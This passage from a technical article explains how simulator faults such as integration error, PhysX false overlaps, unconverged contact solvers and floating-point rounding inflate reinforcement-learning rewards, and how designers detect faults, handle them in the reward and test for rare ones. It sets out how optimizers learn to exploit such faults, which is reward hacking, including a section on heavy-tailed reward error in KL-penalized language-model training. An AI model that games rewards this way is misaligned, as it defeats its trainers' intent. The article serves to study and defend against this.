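because the two terms that contain *x* times *v* cancel. Each step therefore multiplies the energy by 1 + (w h)², wherever the mass is in its swing. With *h* = 0.01 s, *w h* is 0.1 and the energy grows by 1 per cent a step, or about 21,000-fold in 1,000 steps. A mass released 0.1 m from rest starts with 0.5 J. These are its energies after ten simulated seconds:

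| Time step | Number of steps | Energy after 10 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 1,000 | 10,480 J |
| 0.005 s | 2,000 | 74 J |
| 0.001 s | 10,000 | 1.36 J |
| 0.0001 s | 100,000 | 0.55 J |

In the first row, the mass ends up swinging about 14.5 m to each side. A limit of 10^10 on its acceleration, like the one in MuJoCo, would take about 42 simulated seconds to trigger.

Higher precision does not prevent the energy growth. NSan's 128-bit shadow of a 64-bit program also reaches 10,480 J, and the two results agree to about twelve digits. In 32 bits, rounding changes the final energy by less than 0.1 per cent. NSan might warn as the mass passes through its rest position, where a tiny error is large relative to *x*, but that warning would be unrelated to the growth.

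The semi-implicit Euler method, MuJoCo's default, does help. It updates the velocity first and uses the new velocity to update the position. With the same step of 0.01 s, the energy varies between about 0.476 and 0.526 J without growing. Backward Euler, which uses the forces at the end of the step, divides the energy by 1 + (w h)² at each step and leaves almost none after ten seconds. *SORS* (2025), which presents a simulator for soft robots, describes this energy loss as a tradeoff for backward Euler's stability and offers the Crank-Nicolson method as an alternative that preserves energy. Artificial damping can also inflate a reward, for example if the designer rewards a robot for landing softly.

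Shortening the time step reduces time-step error but can make rounding error worse. Suppose a robot draws 0.6 watts while its energy meter reads 100,000 J, where adjacent floating-point values are 0.0078 J apart. In a 0.01 s step the robot uses 0.006 J, and the meter rises by 0.0078 J after rounding. If the step is halved to 0.005 s, the robot uses only 0.003 J per step, which is rounded away, so the reading never increases.

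### A false overlap in PhysX

A single constant can add energy to a simulation, as a recent case shows. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SimuGuard, a tool that records every physics step of a robot benchmark. In one rollout, a robot places a 10-gram can in a basket and lets go. PhysX then registers the can as inside the basket's wall and pushes it out within one step. The can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 m/s, a gain of 2.4 J in kinetic energy, while no part of the robot touches it.

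The can and the wall were not overlapping. PhysX 5.3.1 calculates the distance between two objects by building triangles and discarding those below a size limit. The limit was 2^-23, the spacing of 32-bit numbers just above 1, applied to a quantity measured in metres. This excludes triangles with an area below about 1.7 square centimetres, which occur naturally with thin walls. PhysX 5.4.0 lowered the limit to 2^-46. With the lower limit, one robot-control model succeeded in 98 of 100 rollouts instead of 89, and SimuGuard found no more ejections.

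This error mostly hurt the policies, which had not learned to exploit it. On five tasks with thin-walled containers, an ejection occurred in 40 of the same model's 44 failures, but also in 19 of its successes. In some of those successes, the can fell back into the basket. When Zhou and colleagues replayed the 19 with the same actions and a slower push, ten failed. Some may have failed because the recorded actions no longer suited the changed motion, but the result suggests that the error sometimes produced a success. An algorithm that trained on success would reinforce such rollouts.

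### Contact solvers that stop too early

Even with correct contacts, the simulator has to find forces that satisfy all of them at once. It usually does this by repeated approximation and may stop before the forces are right.

Two 1 kg boxes are stacked on the ground, and a solver handles one contact at a time. In a step of 0.01 s, gravity gives each box a downward speed of 0.098 m/s. The solver first stops the lower box at the ground. It then handles the contact between the boxes, which shares the upper box's speed between them, so both move down at 0.049 m/s. Each further pass halves this speed. After ten passes it is about 0.0001 m/s, but a solver limited to one pass leaves the stack sinking into the floor at 0.049 m/s. The one-pass solver also underestimates the force on the ground, and therefore the friction that keeps a foot from slipping.

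MuJoCo has two diagnostics for this. The first, `solver_niter`, is the number of iterations in the latest step. MuJoCo's default solver usually needs two or three, so reaching the maximum is suspicious. The second compares forward dynamics, which calculates accelerations from forces, with inverse dynamics, which calculates forces from accelerations. MuJoCo computes the inverse with exact formulas, so any difference comes from a forward solver that has not converged. The designer can turn on this comparison along with MuJoCo's calculation of energy:

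```python
flags = mujoco.mjtEnableBit
model.opt.enableflags |= flags.mjENBL_FWDINV | flags.mjENBL_ENERGY

mujoco.mj_step(model, data)
hit_limit = data.solver_niter.max() >= model.opt.iterations
joint_gap, constraint_gap = data.solver_fwdinv
potential, kinetic = data.energy
```

Both solver diagnostics can give false alarms. A solver may reach an acceptable answer on its last permitted iteration. The forward-inverse difference is an absolute force, so it can be larger for a heavy robot than for a light one even when the heavy robot's relative error is smaller. Dividing by the total contact force makes the two robots' values comparable.

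Neither diagnostic detects time-step error or a false contact, because the solver can satisfy the wrong equations perfectly. In a test without a robot, Zhou and colleagues placed the can in 300 positions inside the basket, and PhysX threw it out in 91 per cent of them. With more solver iterations, the rate was still 90 per cent, and the can's typical exit speed nearly doubled, from 8.8 to 16.8 m/s.

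### Checking the energy balance

An energy check can detect errors from any of these sources if they add energy. Over each step, the designer computes

surplus = energy after − energy before − work done by the motors.

The motors' work is the sum of each joint's torque times its speed, multiplied by the time step. Friction and damping only remove energy, so the surplus should never be much above zero. For the ejected can, the surplus would be 2.4 J.

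The tolerance is difficult to set. Explicit Euler adds 1 per cent to the spring's energy in each step, but the harmless wobble of the semi-implicit method can add as much as about 1 per cent in some steps, so a single-step limit that catches the first would also flag the second. Over 100 steps, however, explicit Euler multiplies the energy by 2.7, while the semi-implicit method keeps it within a narrow band.

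Bouncing can also cause false alarms. A soft contact stores energy as it compresses and returns it on the rebound, so an energy balance that omits the stored energy shows a surplus on every bounce. A surplus also appears if the environment pushes the robot to test its stability and the designer doesn't count that work. Friction, by contrast, can hide a real energy gain. Water drag constantly removed energy from Sims's swimmers, so the check would have needed an estimate of the drag to detect the energy added by integration errors.

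MuJoCo's documentation describes a test of the integrator alone. If the designer disables motors, all damping and friction, and one-sided constraints such as contacts, total energy should stay constant, and any change is an integration error.

A program can also use an energy jump to decide when to redo a step. *ReLaTS* (2026) trains an agent to choose the time step in simulations of bodies that attract one another by gravity. If the energy error jumps after a step, the program repeats the calculation with a shorter time step, up to four times. This prevented the energy jumps that the agent's bad choices had caused.

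### Repeating a step at half the length

Time-step error shrinks with the time step, so the designer can estimate it by computing one full step and then two half steps from the same state. For the spring released at 0.1 m, the explicit Euler method gives

| Calculation | Position after 0.01 s |
|---|---|
| One step of 0.01 s | 0.1 m |
| Two steps of 0.005 s | 0.09975 m |
| Exact solution | 0.0995 m |

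The first two results differ by 0.25 mm, which is about the remaining error in the second, so this error can be estimated without an exact solution.

*CENIC* (Kurtz and Castro, 2025) builds this comparison into a robot simulator. If the difference exceeds the user's accuracy setting, CENIC rejects the step and tries a shorter one. On a task in which a robot tips utensils onto a wire rack, the fixed-step version needed 1 ms steps to remove all visible faults and ran at 21 per cent of real-time speed. CENIC removed them while running at 342 per cent of real-time speed, because it took short steps only during difficult collisions.

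Impacts are the main source of false alarms. When a ball hits a table, two simulations may place the impact a millisecond apart. During that millisecond one ball is falling while the other is rising, so their velocities differ greatly even though their paths are nearly the same. Kurtz and Castro therefore compare only positions. Chaotic simulations also drift apart from each other, as they do from their shadow trajectories, so whole rollouts are a poor basis for comparison.

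The simulator can cause two more false alarms. MuJoCo limits the response time of a contact to at least two time steps, so a contact set to 8 ms gets 10 ms when the step is 5 ms. Halving the step allows the 8 ms setting and makes the ground stiffer, which changes the physics as well as the accuracy. PhysX does not restore a saved state exactly when objects are touching. Zhou and colleagues found that the restored simulation drifted from the original by millimetres to centimetres, so they replay every rollout from the start.

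### Running the policy in a second simulator

Rerunning a simulation with half the time step tests how accurately the simulator solves its equations, but not whether the equations are correct. Comparing the results with those of another simulator, which has different equations and different bugs, may reveal errors in the equations.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes policies that exploited their simulators, which were neural networks trained on recordings of a walking robot. When policies trained in one group of these networks were run in that same group, at most 0.2 per cent of 512 rollouts ended in a fall. In a physics engine, the same policies fell in all 80 rollouts. The recordings contained no falls, so the networks had no examples of falling to learn from. A range check on the networks' output would probably have found nothing, because upright walking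 is what the designer expects to see.

Disagreement alone doesn't show which simulator is wrong. When Kurtz and Castro dropped a model of a four-legged robot onto the ground, MuJoCo let it sink by up to 3.1 cm and CENIC by 6.4 mm, with the same time step. Both results looked plausible. A policy that depends on firm ground might fail in MuJoCo without having exploited anything in CENIC. Agreement is also inconclusive if the simulators share an approximation. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that soft contact can let a part slide into a tight hole where the real part would jam. Two simulators with soft contact might both reward that insertion.

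### Limits on each part of the reward

The check that needs the least computation is a range assertion, such as the limit of 20 m/s on the robot's speed in the reset example. Range assertions work best on the individual quantities used to compute a reward. The mass on the spring starts with 0.5 J of energy and should never exceed 1 m/s, so a limit of 1.5 m/s would catch the explicit Euler error after about one simulated second. For contact, the designer can limit how deeply objects overlap.

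Designers often fail to check the trained policy's rollouts for overlap. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) found that, in one group of methods that teach robot hands to imitate recorded motion, researchers measured overlap only on the recording, if at all. One of these methods reported 94.6 per cent grasp success but no measure of overlap, so a hand whose fingers pass into an object could score well.

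Some assertions can run before training. *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (2026) proposes leaving a settled object alone and checking that it moves less than 1 mm and turns less than 0.01 radians. The designer should also check the starting positions. In LIBERO, a benchmark that uses MuJoCo, Zhou and colleagues found that 650 of 2,000 stored starting states placed objects inside the floor or table, up to 37.7 mm deep.

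Limits that suit one task can produce many false alarms on another. SimuGuard flags objects that suddenly speed up after a contact, unless gravity or a push from the robot can explain their speed. On the can task, human reviewers agreed with 37 of 40 reports. On two other benchmarks, with the same thresholds, they confirmed only 26 and 30 per cent of the reports they checked. An overlap limit of 2 mm would likewise reject the four-legged robot's landing in both MuJoCo and CENIC.

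Loose limits miss simulator errors that produce only small gains. Cheney's soft robots moved by many small pushes from the ground, and a speed limit would have caught them only if they travelled faster than a real soft robot could plausibly crawl.

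## What reward the agent receives when a check fires

When a check fires during training, the designer doesn't trust the reward, but the training algorithm still needs a number. The program can stop training, end the rollout early, apply a penalty, replace the reward or discard the rollout. Unless it stops training, its response becomes part of the task the agent learns, because the algorithm doesn't distinguish fault-handling rules from the environment's other rules. If a fault gives the agent more total reward than ordinary behaviour does, training makes the fault more frequent.

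### Stopping training

Stopping training at the first fault preserves the evidence and creates no incentive for the agent, because no update follows. In the forum thread *Policy returning NaN weights and NaN biases*, a user was training a policy to control a robot's joints. Repeated large actions made the simulator return NaN joint states, and eventually every environment returned a reward of 0. The user let training run for 30 million steps, hoping that the policy would learn to avoid large actions, but no reward could have corrected the policy because most of the network's weights had become NaN. The user then made the environment raise an error at the first NaN, found that the policy's actions were already NaN when they reached the environment, and traced the NaNs to the gradients.

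Stopping training is too disruptive for a long run with rare faults. If one robot step in ten million produces a NaN, 4,096 robots will produce one after about 2,400 steps each, or 49 seconds of simulated time at 50 steps per second.

### Ending the rollout

Many environments end the affected robot's rollout and start a new one. Whether this deters faults depends on whether the rewards the robot gives up are positive or negative.

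Suppose a robot receives −1 for every step until it reaches a goal, and a good policy needs 200 steps, for a total of −200. A policy that triggers a NaN at step 10 and ends the rollout without a penalty scores −10. Breaking the simulator scores 190 points more than completing the task and is much easier to learn.

If the robot instead receives +1 for every step it stays upright, it earns 200 over 200 steps but only 10 if a NaN ends the episode at step 10. Ending the episode when a check fires therefore discourages the fault in this case.

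The Hopper task in Gymnasium, a widely used collection of reinforcement-learning environments, has rewards of the second sort. A one-legged robot receives 1 for every step on which it is "healthy", plus a reward for forward speed and minus a small penalty for control effort. By default, an unhealthy state ends the rollout. One condition for health is that nearly all the positions and velocities lie between −100 and 100, a test that a NaN also fails. The documentation of Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, lists a non-finite state value as a reason for ending the rollout, and MotrixLab's *Single-Leg Hopping Robot* has a similar condition for invalid observations. These checks may miss a NaN that appears suddenly if MuJoCo first resets the robot to its reference pose.

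Hopper's health bonus provides most of the deterrent against faults. Rollouts last up to 1,000 steps, so a robot that stands still earns about 1,000, but it loses about 990 of that if a fault ends the rollout at step 10. If a designer sets the bonus to zero, a robot that cannot yet hop forward receives only control penalties. Ending the rollout early avoids further penalties, so the same health check would encourage faults instead of deterring them.

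### Treating the fault as a time limit

Rollouts also end when time runs out, regardless of how well the robot is doing. Many algorithms therefore distinguish a true ending, after which the agent receives no more reward, from a time limit, after which it could have continued. At a time limit, the learner adds an estimate of the reward the agent would still have received. This estimate comes from a value function, usually a neural network trained alongside the policy.

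In the −1 task, an accurate estimate after step 10 is −190. Adding it to the −10 already received gives −200, so the fault no longer raises the agent's return. In the +1 task, the estimate is +190 and the total is 200, so the fault no longer lowers the return.

The estimate needs a valid state as its input. After a NaN, the value network would return NaN, so the program has to use the last valid state, the one in which the robot chose the faulty action. This makes the estimate depend on itself. Most algorithms also discount future rewards, multiplying a reward *n* steps ahead by γ^n, where γ is slightly below 1. If the policy always triggers the fault from state *s*, and every step gives the reward *r*, the learned value settles at

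V(s) = r + γ V(s), so V(s) = r / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, this reward is −100 in the task that gives −1 per step, as if the robot stayed in state *s* and received −1 per step forever. Reaching the goal from *s* in 191 steps would give a discounted return of about −85, so triggering the fault is now the worse choice.

In the +1 task, the value is +100, as if the robot stood upright forever. If a fall counts as a true ending, a robot about to fall would receive almost no further reward, but if it breaks the simulator first, the learner credits it with up to 100. Treating faults as time limits can therefore reward them in the tasks where a true ending would have deterred them.

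DeepMind's dm_control, a package of MuJoCo tasks and tools, returns a discount along with the reward at every step (Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues, 2020, *dm_control*). On the last step of a rollout, a discount of 0 marks a true ending, and a discount of 1 means the learner should treat the rollout as if it could have continued. The designer of a new task supplies separate functions for the reward, the discount and the decision to end. Tassa and colleagues recommend computing all three together after each step, because they usually depend on one another. A check placed there can set the reward and discount to 0 and end the rollout at the same time.

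Those settings suit dm_control, whose task rewards lie between 0 and 1. Since no step gives a negative reward, the agent can never gain by ending a rollout early. If a designer adds a negative reward for energy use, the agent could gain by doing so.

### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty can make an early ending unattractive even where rewards are negative. In the −1 task, a penalty *P* for a NaN at step 10 removes the gain if

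−10 − P < −200, so P > 190.

A penalty of 200 is large enough only for a policy that already reaches the goal in 200 steps, since a fault on the first step would save it 199 points. An untrained policy may wander until a time limit of 1,000 steps and score −1,000. With a penalty of 200, a NaN at step 10 would give it −210, which is 790 points better. The agent is most likely to learn to trigger the fault at this stage, when it has no better option. The penalty therefore has to exceed the most the agent could lose by continuing, which is 1,000 here.

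Discounting lowers this figure. With γ = 0.99, rewards of −1 per step sum to a loss of less than 100 over any number of future steps, so a penalty of 100 is always enough to deter the agent. On a plot of undiscounted total rewards, however, a policy that triggers the fault at step 10 scores −110, while one that wanders for 1,000 steps scores −1,000. A designer who selects the saved policy with the highest total would therefore pick the one that triggers the fault.

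Using an enormous penalty to avoid the calculation is unsafe. If the program standardizes rewards, one value of −1,000,000 compresses the differences between the ordinary rewards in the batch, just as a reward of 10^12 does. A penalty also gives the agent an incentive to stay just below the check's threshold, where a smaller error may still increase its reward.

### When the task itself triggers the fault

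mjlab's setting for ending the rollout of a robot whose state contains a NaN is called `nan_detection`. mjlab's *FAQ & Troubleshooting* explains why this is useful. Without it, the NaN can reach the policy network, which then outputs an invalid standard deviation for its actions, and the whole training run crashes. With `nan_detection`, only the affected robot starts again. The example in the documentation sets `time_out=False`, so the learner treats the fault as a true ending and adds no estimate of future reward.

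mjlab calls the setting "a band-aid, not a cure". If the NaNs occur when the robot grasps an object, and grasping is the goal, the rollout ends before the robot receives its reward, and the policy never learns to grasp.

A penalty makes this worse. Suppose that a successful grasp earns 50 points, that 30 per cent of attempts produce a NaN through no fault of the policy, and that the other attempts succeed. Without a penalty, an attempt earns 35 points on average. With a penalty of 200, it earns

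0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 200 = −25,

so the policy learns to leave the object alone. Any penalty above about 117 has this effect. If the same task charges 1 point per step over 200 steps, a penalty that deters deliberate faults near the start is also large enough to deter grasping. No single number satisfies both requirements, and the designer has to repair the contact that causes the NaN.

mjlab logs how often the setting ends a rollout, and its documentation advises designers to watch this figure closely. A falling count is ambiguous, because the policy may have learned to grasp more gently or may have stopped grasping. Plotting the number of attempted grasps next to it would distinguish the two.

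### Replacing the value

Replacement keeps the rollout going with a number that the designer chooses. NumPy and PyTorch both have a function for this, `nan_to_num`, and both choose a number if the designer doesn't. The defaults come from NumPy's documentation of the function and from PyTorch's *torch.nan_to_num*:

| Invalid reward | NumPy, 64-bit values | PyTorch, 32-bit values |
|---|---|---|
| NaN | 0 | 0 |
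| Infinity | 1.8 × 10^308 | 3.4 × 10^38 |
| Minus infinity | −1.8 × 10^308 | −3.4 × 10^38 |

By default, PyTorch and NumPy replace infinity with the largest finite number the format can hold. In the energy meter's infinite case, PyTorch returns 3.4 × 10^38 where the correct reward is 333. The agent still has an incentive to produce the error, but a test for infinite rewards no longer detects it, though two such rewards in one rollout usually add up to infinity again. A single 64-bit replacement from NumPy becomes infinite as soon as the training program converts it to 32 bits.

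Replacing a NaN with 0 can favor or penalize the failure, depending on the task's other rewards. If every ordinary step gives a reward of −1, 0 is the best reward available. When the robot's state becomes NaN at step 10 and stays NaN, the reward is 0 from then on, and the rollout scores −9. In a dm_control task, 0 is the lowest reward. In the energy meter's NaN case, 0 happens to be correct because the robot has not moved.

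Repeating the last valid reward is no safer. A robot that breaks the simulator while running at 3 m/s would keep earning the reward for that speed without running.

A replacement should be no better than the worst reward that an ordinary step can give. For the −1 task, the designer can write

```python
bad = not np.isfinite(reward)
reward = np.nan_to_num(reward, nan=-1.0, posinf=-1.0, neginf=-1.0)
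```

and log `bad`, since the cleaned reward no longer reveals the fault. A robot in a broken simulation then continues to pay until the time limit. This rule is harsh on the energy meter's infinite case, where the robot did move efficiently and would lose its reward for one of its best steps.

The following totals are for a NaN that appears at step 10 and persists, in a task of 200 steps:

| Response | −1 per step | +1 per step |
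|---|---|---|
| No fault occurs | −200 | 200 |
| End the rollout | −10 | 10 |
| End it as a time limit, with an accurate estimate | −200 | 200 |
| End it with a penalty of 200 | −210 | −190 |
| Continue, with each NaN reward replaced by 0 | −9 | 9 |

### Discarding the rollout

Ending a rollout when a check fires leaves the earlier rewards in the batch, and some of them may be wrong. The braking robot in the MuJoCo example received a reward of 144,179 two actions before MuJoCo's check fired. Discarding the whole rollout removes such rewards, and the algorithm neither reinforces nor punishes the actions that led to the fault.

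The cost is a biased sample. Suppose that a robot can walk carefully, which always earns 8, or run. Running earns 10 when it goes well, but in 60 per cent of rollouts the robot lands hard. A hard landing would earn 2 in an accurate simulation, but here it triggers a NaN. Running is really worth

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2.

After the program discards the faulty rollouts, every remaining rollout in which the agent runs earns 10, so training favours running over walking. The policy learns to take a risk because the bad outcomes are missing from its training data.

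Discarding rollouts that contain a fault distorts the data even when the faults have nothing to do with the robot's behaviour. If each step has a 0.1 per cent chance of a fault, about 90 per cent of 100-step rollouts are kept but only 37 per cent of 1,000-step rollouts. In a task where a fall ends the rollout, a batch that began with equal numbers of each length would end up with 71 per cent short ones, over-representing robots that fell early. Keeping the part of each rollout before the fault avoids losing the long ones, but the designer must then decide again whether to treat the cut as a true ending or a time limit.

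RLlib, the reinforcement-learning library that the forum user was running, provides an exception for environments that crash regularly, such as those connected to an external simulator. When an environment raises this exception, RLlib catches it and resets the environment. According to the documentation of Ray, the project that includes RLlib, this can lead to an endless loop of resets. A policy that triggers the fault at the start of every rollout could cause such a loop. If the program discards each attempt, the algorithm gets no data it can use to change the policy.

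Discarding a rollout is easiest to justify when faults are rare and the designer records how many rollouts each policy loses. When the energy meter causes the fault, the robot's motion is valid and only the reward is wrong. If the simulator logs the energy used in each step, the program can recompute the reward as `metres / used` and keep the rollout. After a physics failure, the program can't recompute the reward because there is no valid motion to compute it from.

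## Whether testing reaches the states an optimizer finds

A designer can choose a sensible response to every check and still train on reward anomalies, because a runtime check can detect anomalies only in states that the program reaches. Before training, designers usually test an environment with random actions or a simple controller. A trained policy reaches other states, so an environment can pass all its tests and still contain a fault that appears during training.

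*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prints a typical smoke test, a short run meant to catch obvious errors. The test takes 100 steps and checks, among other things, that the reward is a Python `float`. NaN and infinity are also Python floats, so both pass. Adding `math.isfinite` would catch them, but the test would still miss the energy meter's faults. At 1 J per step, a new robot's meter reads only 100 J when the test ends, and the meter doesn't start losing increments of 0.003 J until it reaches 65,536 J.

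### Covering lines and covering values

Code coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that its tests run. The energy-meter reward reaches 100 per cent with a single test:

```python
def reward(metres, before, after):
    return metres / (after - before)

def test_reward():
    assert reward(1.0, 10.0, 12.0) == 0.5
```

The readings are small and the robot uses 2 J, so the test reaches none of the four cases. Value coverage, the share of possible inputs that the tests sample, is almost zero because this test tries only one of the roughly 1.8 × 10^19 combinations of two 32-bit readings.

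High code coverage is easy to get even for numerical programs. *Achieving High Coverage for Floating-point Code via Unconstrained Programming (Extended Version)* (Fu and Su, 2017) presents CoverMe, which builds a function whose lowest points are inputs that take an untested branch, then minimizes it to find those inputs. On Sun's C library of mathematical functions, CoverMe averaged 90.8 per cent branch coverage in 6.9 seconds.

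A designer could apply the same idea by adding a branch such as `if energy == 0` to the reward function and having the tool search for values that reach it. The tool would soon find two equal meter readings, such as 5 J and 5 J. The designer might dismiss this input as impossible, because a moving robot always uses some energy. To show that rounding can produce equal readings, a test must include the step where the simulator adds to the meter.

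Random testing works well here when the tests include the addition. If each test draws a reading between 0 and 100,000 J and an energy use between 0 and 10 J, about one test in 4,500 gives a difference of zero. Other faults occur in a much smaller part of the range. *A Mathematics-Guided Approach to Floating-Point Error Detection* (2025) describes a search tool that tried about 2,860 numbers between −100 and 100 on one mathematical function without finding any of the inputs that cause large errors.

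Tools that search for inputs that trigger exceptions improve on random sampling. In NVIDIA's CUDA Math library, Rathnasuriya and colleagues found 13 overflow, underflow and special-value bugs with random sampling, 28 with a search that learns from earlier inputs, and 36 with their own method, which changes individual bits of ordinary numbers. *Automatically Detecting Numerical Instability in Machine Learning Applications via Soft Assertions* (2025) instead trains models that indicate how to change an input to make an unstable function fail.

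Testing by changing individual bits works well for the energy meter. When the meter is at 100,000 J, half of the eight possible one-bit changes to the exponent of 1 J produce an amount too small to change the reading. Such tests are practical for a formula with two or three inputs. But a simulator's inputs include the robot's whole state and every action in the rollout, and a policy may be unable to produce the combination that triggers a given fault.

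### The odds of meeting a rare fault

Suppose that a faulty state occurs in one of every 10 million rollouts under the policy that the designer uses for testing. The chance that *n* independent rollouts all miss it is

(1 − 10^-7)^n ≈ e^(−n / 10^7).

| Rollouts | Chance of meeting the fault at least once |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 10% |
| 10 million | 63% |
| 30 million | 95% |

A test of 100,000 rollouts therefore misses the fault 99 per cent of the time. A training run of 10 million rollouts has a 63 per cent chance of hitting it, even if the policy never changes. If all 100,000 test rollouts are clean, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the fault occurs in fewer than about 3 of every 100,000 rollouts, which still allows up to about 300 faulty rollouts in the training run.

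### What optimization does to the odds

Training also changes the policy, and a formula for one common setting shows by how much. Some algorithms discourage the policy from moving far from its starting version. They subtract a penalty of *b* times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's new and old probabilities. If *p₀(x)* is the starting probability of outcome *x* and *p(x)* the new one, the algorithm maximizes

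Σ p(x) r(x) − b Σ p(x) log(p(x) / p₀(x)).

Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to 1, gives

p(x) = p₀(x) exp(r(x) / b) / Z,

where *Z* is the number that makes them sum to 1. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use the same result for language models.

Suppose the faulty outcome starts with a probability of 10^-7 and has a reward 100 higher than every other outcome's, and *b* is 5. The formula multiplies its probability by e^20, about 485 million, giving it a weight of 48.5, compared with 1 for all other outcomes combined. Its new probability is 48.5 / 49.5, or 98 per cent.

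| Extra reward for the fault | Probability at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00001% |
| 50 | 0.2% |
| 80 | 47% |
| 100 | 98% |

The switch comes at an extra reward of *b* × ln(10^7), about 81. If the fault were a thousand times rarer, the switch would come at about 115. Rarity is weak protection because the switch point rises only with its logarithm. Capping the extra reward at 50, by contrast, keeps the fault at 0.2 per cent. If the reward is infinite, no finite *b* is large enough to prevent the switch.

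*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a more general version, in which the reward is true usefulness plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare, a policy under a KL penalty can reach an arbitrarily high reward while being hardly more useful than at the start. If the error is light-tailed and independent of usefulness, the optimal policy is more useful than the starting one.

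Zhang and colleagues tested this on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it against a small reward model whose scores they raised to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, which keeps the ranking but makes rare high scores enormous. They then evaluated the results with a stronger reward model that was not used in training. Under the KL penalty, the evaluation scores rose at first and then collapsed. Under Rényi divergence, which penalizes large probability ratios more heavily, they usually rose and levelled off. The team created the extreme scores artificially because common reward models seldom appear to produce them, so the experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't show how often it occurs.

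In the example above, Rényi divergence would be only a partial defence. Moving 1 per cent of rollouts to the faulty outcome yields an average reward of 1. The KL penalty for this is about 0.5, but the penalty with Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 35, so small steps towards the fault no longer improve the penalised reward. A policy that triggers the fault every time still receives a reward of 100 and a penalty of about 81 under either measure, so it remains the optimum for any algorithm that can reach it.

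### When the optimizer fails to find the fault

The 98 per cent figure assumes that the policy can choose the outcome freely and that training reaches the optimum. If the fault depends on random numbers in the simulator, the policy may be unable to cause it reliably. Many robotics algorithms, however, limit only how far each update moves from the latest policy. Nothing then pulls the policy back towards its starting version, so the formula overstates the protection.

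An agent also has to reach a fault during training before it can learn from it, because the reward in an unvisited state affects no update, however large it is. *Learning from the Test* (2026) describes the same difficulty with an ordinary goal in the MountainCar task, where a car receives −1 for every step until it reaches a hilltop. At first all actions look equally bad, so the agent has to explore randomly for a long time before it happens to reach the hilltop. A fault far from any well-rewarded behaviour can stay hidden for the same reason.

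The energy meter's fault is much easier to find, because the correct reward leads towards it. Using less energy raises the reward at every stage, long before any step is too small for the meter. Suppose that the meter has passed 65,536 J and that the energy used per step follows a log-normal distribution, in which about two thirds of steps lie within a factor of 3.2 of the median. As the policy becomes more efficient, the share of steps that the meter fails to register grows as follows:

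| Median energy per step | Share of steps that read as zero |
|---|---|
| 1 J | 7 in 10 million |
| 0.1 J | 0.24% |
| 0.01 J | 21% |

The first tenfold gain in efficiency makes the fault more than 3,000 times as common. Tests with the early policy would accurately estimate how often the fault occurs in the first row, but would give no warning of how often it occurs in the third.

### Searching for failures with a learned model

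One reply to the arithmetic is to choose the tests instead of drawing them at random. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested this on two simulated tasks: driving a car without hitting a wall and keeping a humanoid robot on its feet. After about 300,000 training rollouts, a typical humanoid policy fell only once in 110,000 rollouts, so random testing needed more rollouts than training did to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one fall. The team's method uses the records of training:

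1. During training, the program logs each rollout's starting conditions, the stage of training and whether the agent failed.
2. A neural network learns to predict the probability of failure from the first two. Early policies fail often, so it has many failures to learn from.
3. The program draws many starting conditions, runs the final policy from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the policy fails.

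The team compared it with random testing and with replaying the starting conditions that had led to failures in training. These are the average numbers of rollouts needed to find a failure, for the median of five policies:

| Method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Replaying old failures | Found none | 10,000 |
| Learned predictor | 5 | 33 |

Replay may find no failures because a policy may have learned to handle the exact situations in its training data while still failing in others. This happened for one of the five policies on the humanoid task. The predictor reduces testing time by a smaller factor than it reduces the number of rollouts, because its network also needs training. On the humanoid task, it took 76 minutes, compared with 77 hours for random testing, which made it 61 times faster.

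*The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) extended the method to search for varied starting conditions as well as risky ones. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the simple predictor with a world model, a network that learns from the logs how a rollout unfolds step by step. The model generates several complete rollouts from a proposed start and scores how likely they are to end in failure, so the simulator runs only the starts rated most likely to fail.

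Each method in their comparison could run 50 tests in the simulator, and only failures missing from the training log counted. The best searches with the world model found an average of 14.5 new failures on a parking task, 21.5 with a humanoid robot and 12.2 with a self-driving car. The best competing predictors found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8, though the difference on the humanoid could be due to chance. On the parking task, random testing found 0.5 new failures, and replay found none because it only repeats failures already in the log.

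Xu and colleagues also reran logged starting conditions with the final policy. The outcome changed in 2 per cent of cases on parking, 8 per cent on the humanoid and 10 per cent on driving. On the humanoid, 439 old failures became successes, but 406 old successes became failures. A clean rollout from earlier in training is therefore poor evidence about the final policy.

Both studies looked for crashes, falls and similar failures, which become rarer as the policy improves. Uesato and colleagues state that their method depends on earlier agents failing in ways related to how the final agent fails. But a fault that raises the reward, such as a zero reading on the energy meter, becomes more common as the policy improves, so a predictor trained on the early logs would have almost no faults to learn from.

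A graded measure would help more than a check for a zero divisor. The designer can record the smallest energy difference in each rollout, or the number of bits lost to cancellation, and search for conditions that shrink the difference or increase the number of lost bits. These records may also show a trend that the designer can extrapolate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from the most extreme results in a small test to a much larger number of uses, assuming that past inputs represent future ones. A reward designer could similarly extrapolate from 100,000 rollouts to 10 million, but only for a fixed policy, and would have to repeat the forecast as training changes the policy.

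### Agents trained to break the environment

A more direct method is to use an optimizer to look for the faults before the real training begins. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues did this at Electronic Arts with a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26 (*Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, 2026). They trained an attacking player to score, using controls that a human player has, to find shots that the computer-controlled goalkeeper handles badly.

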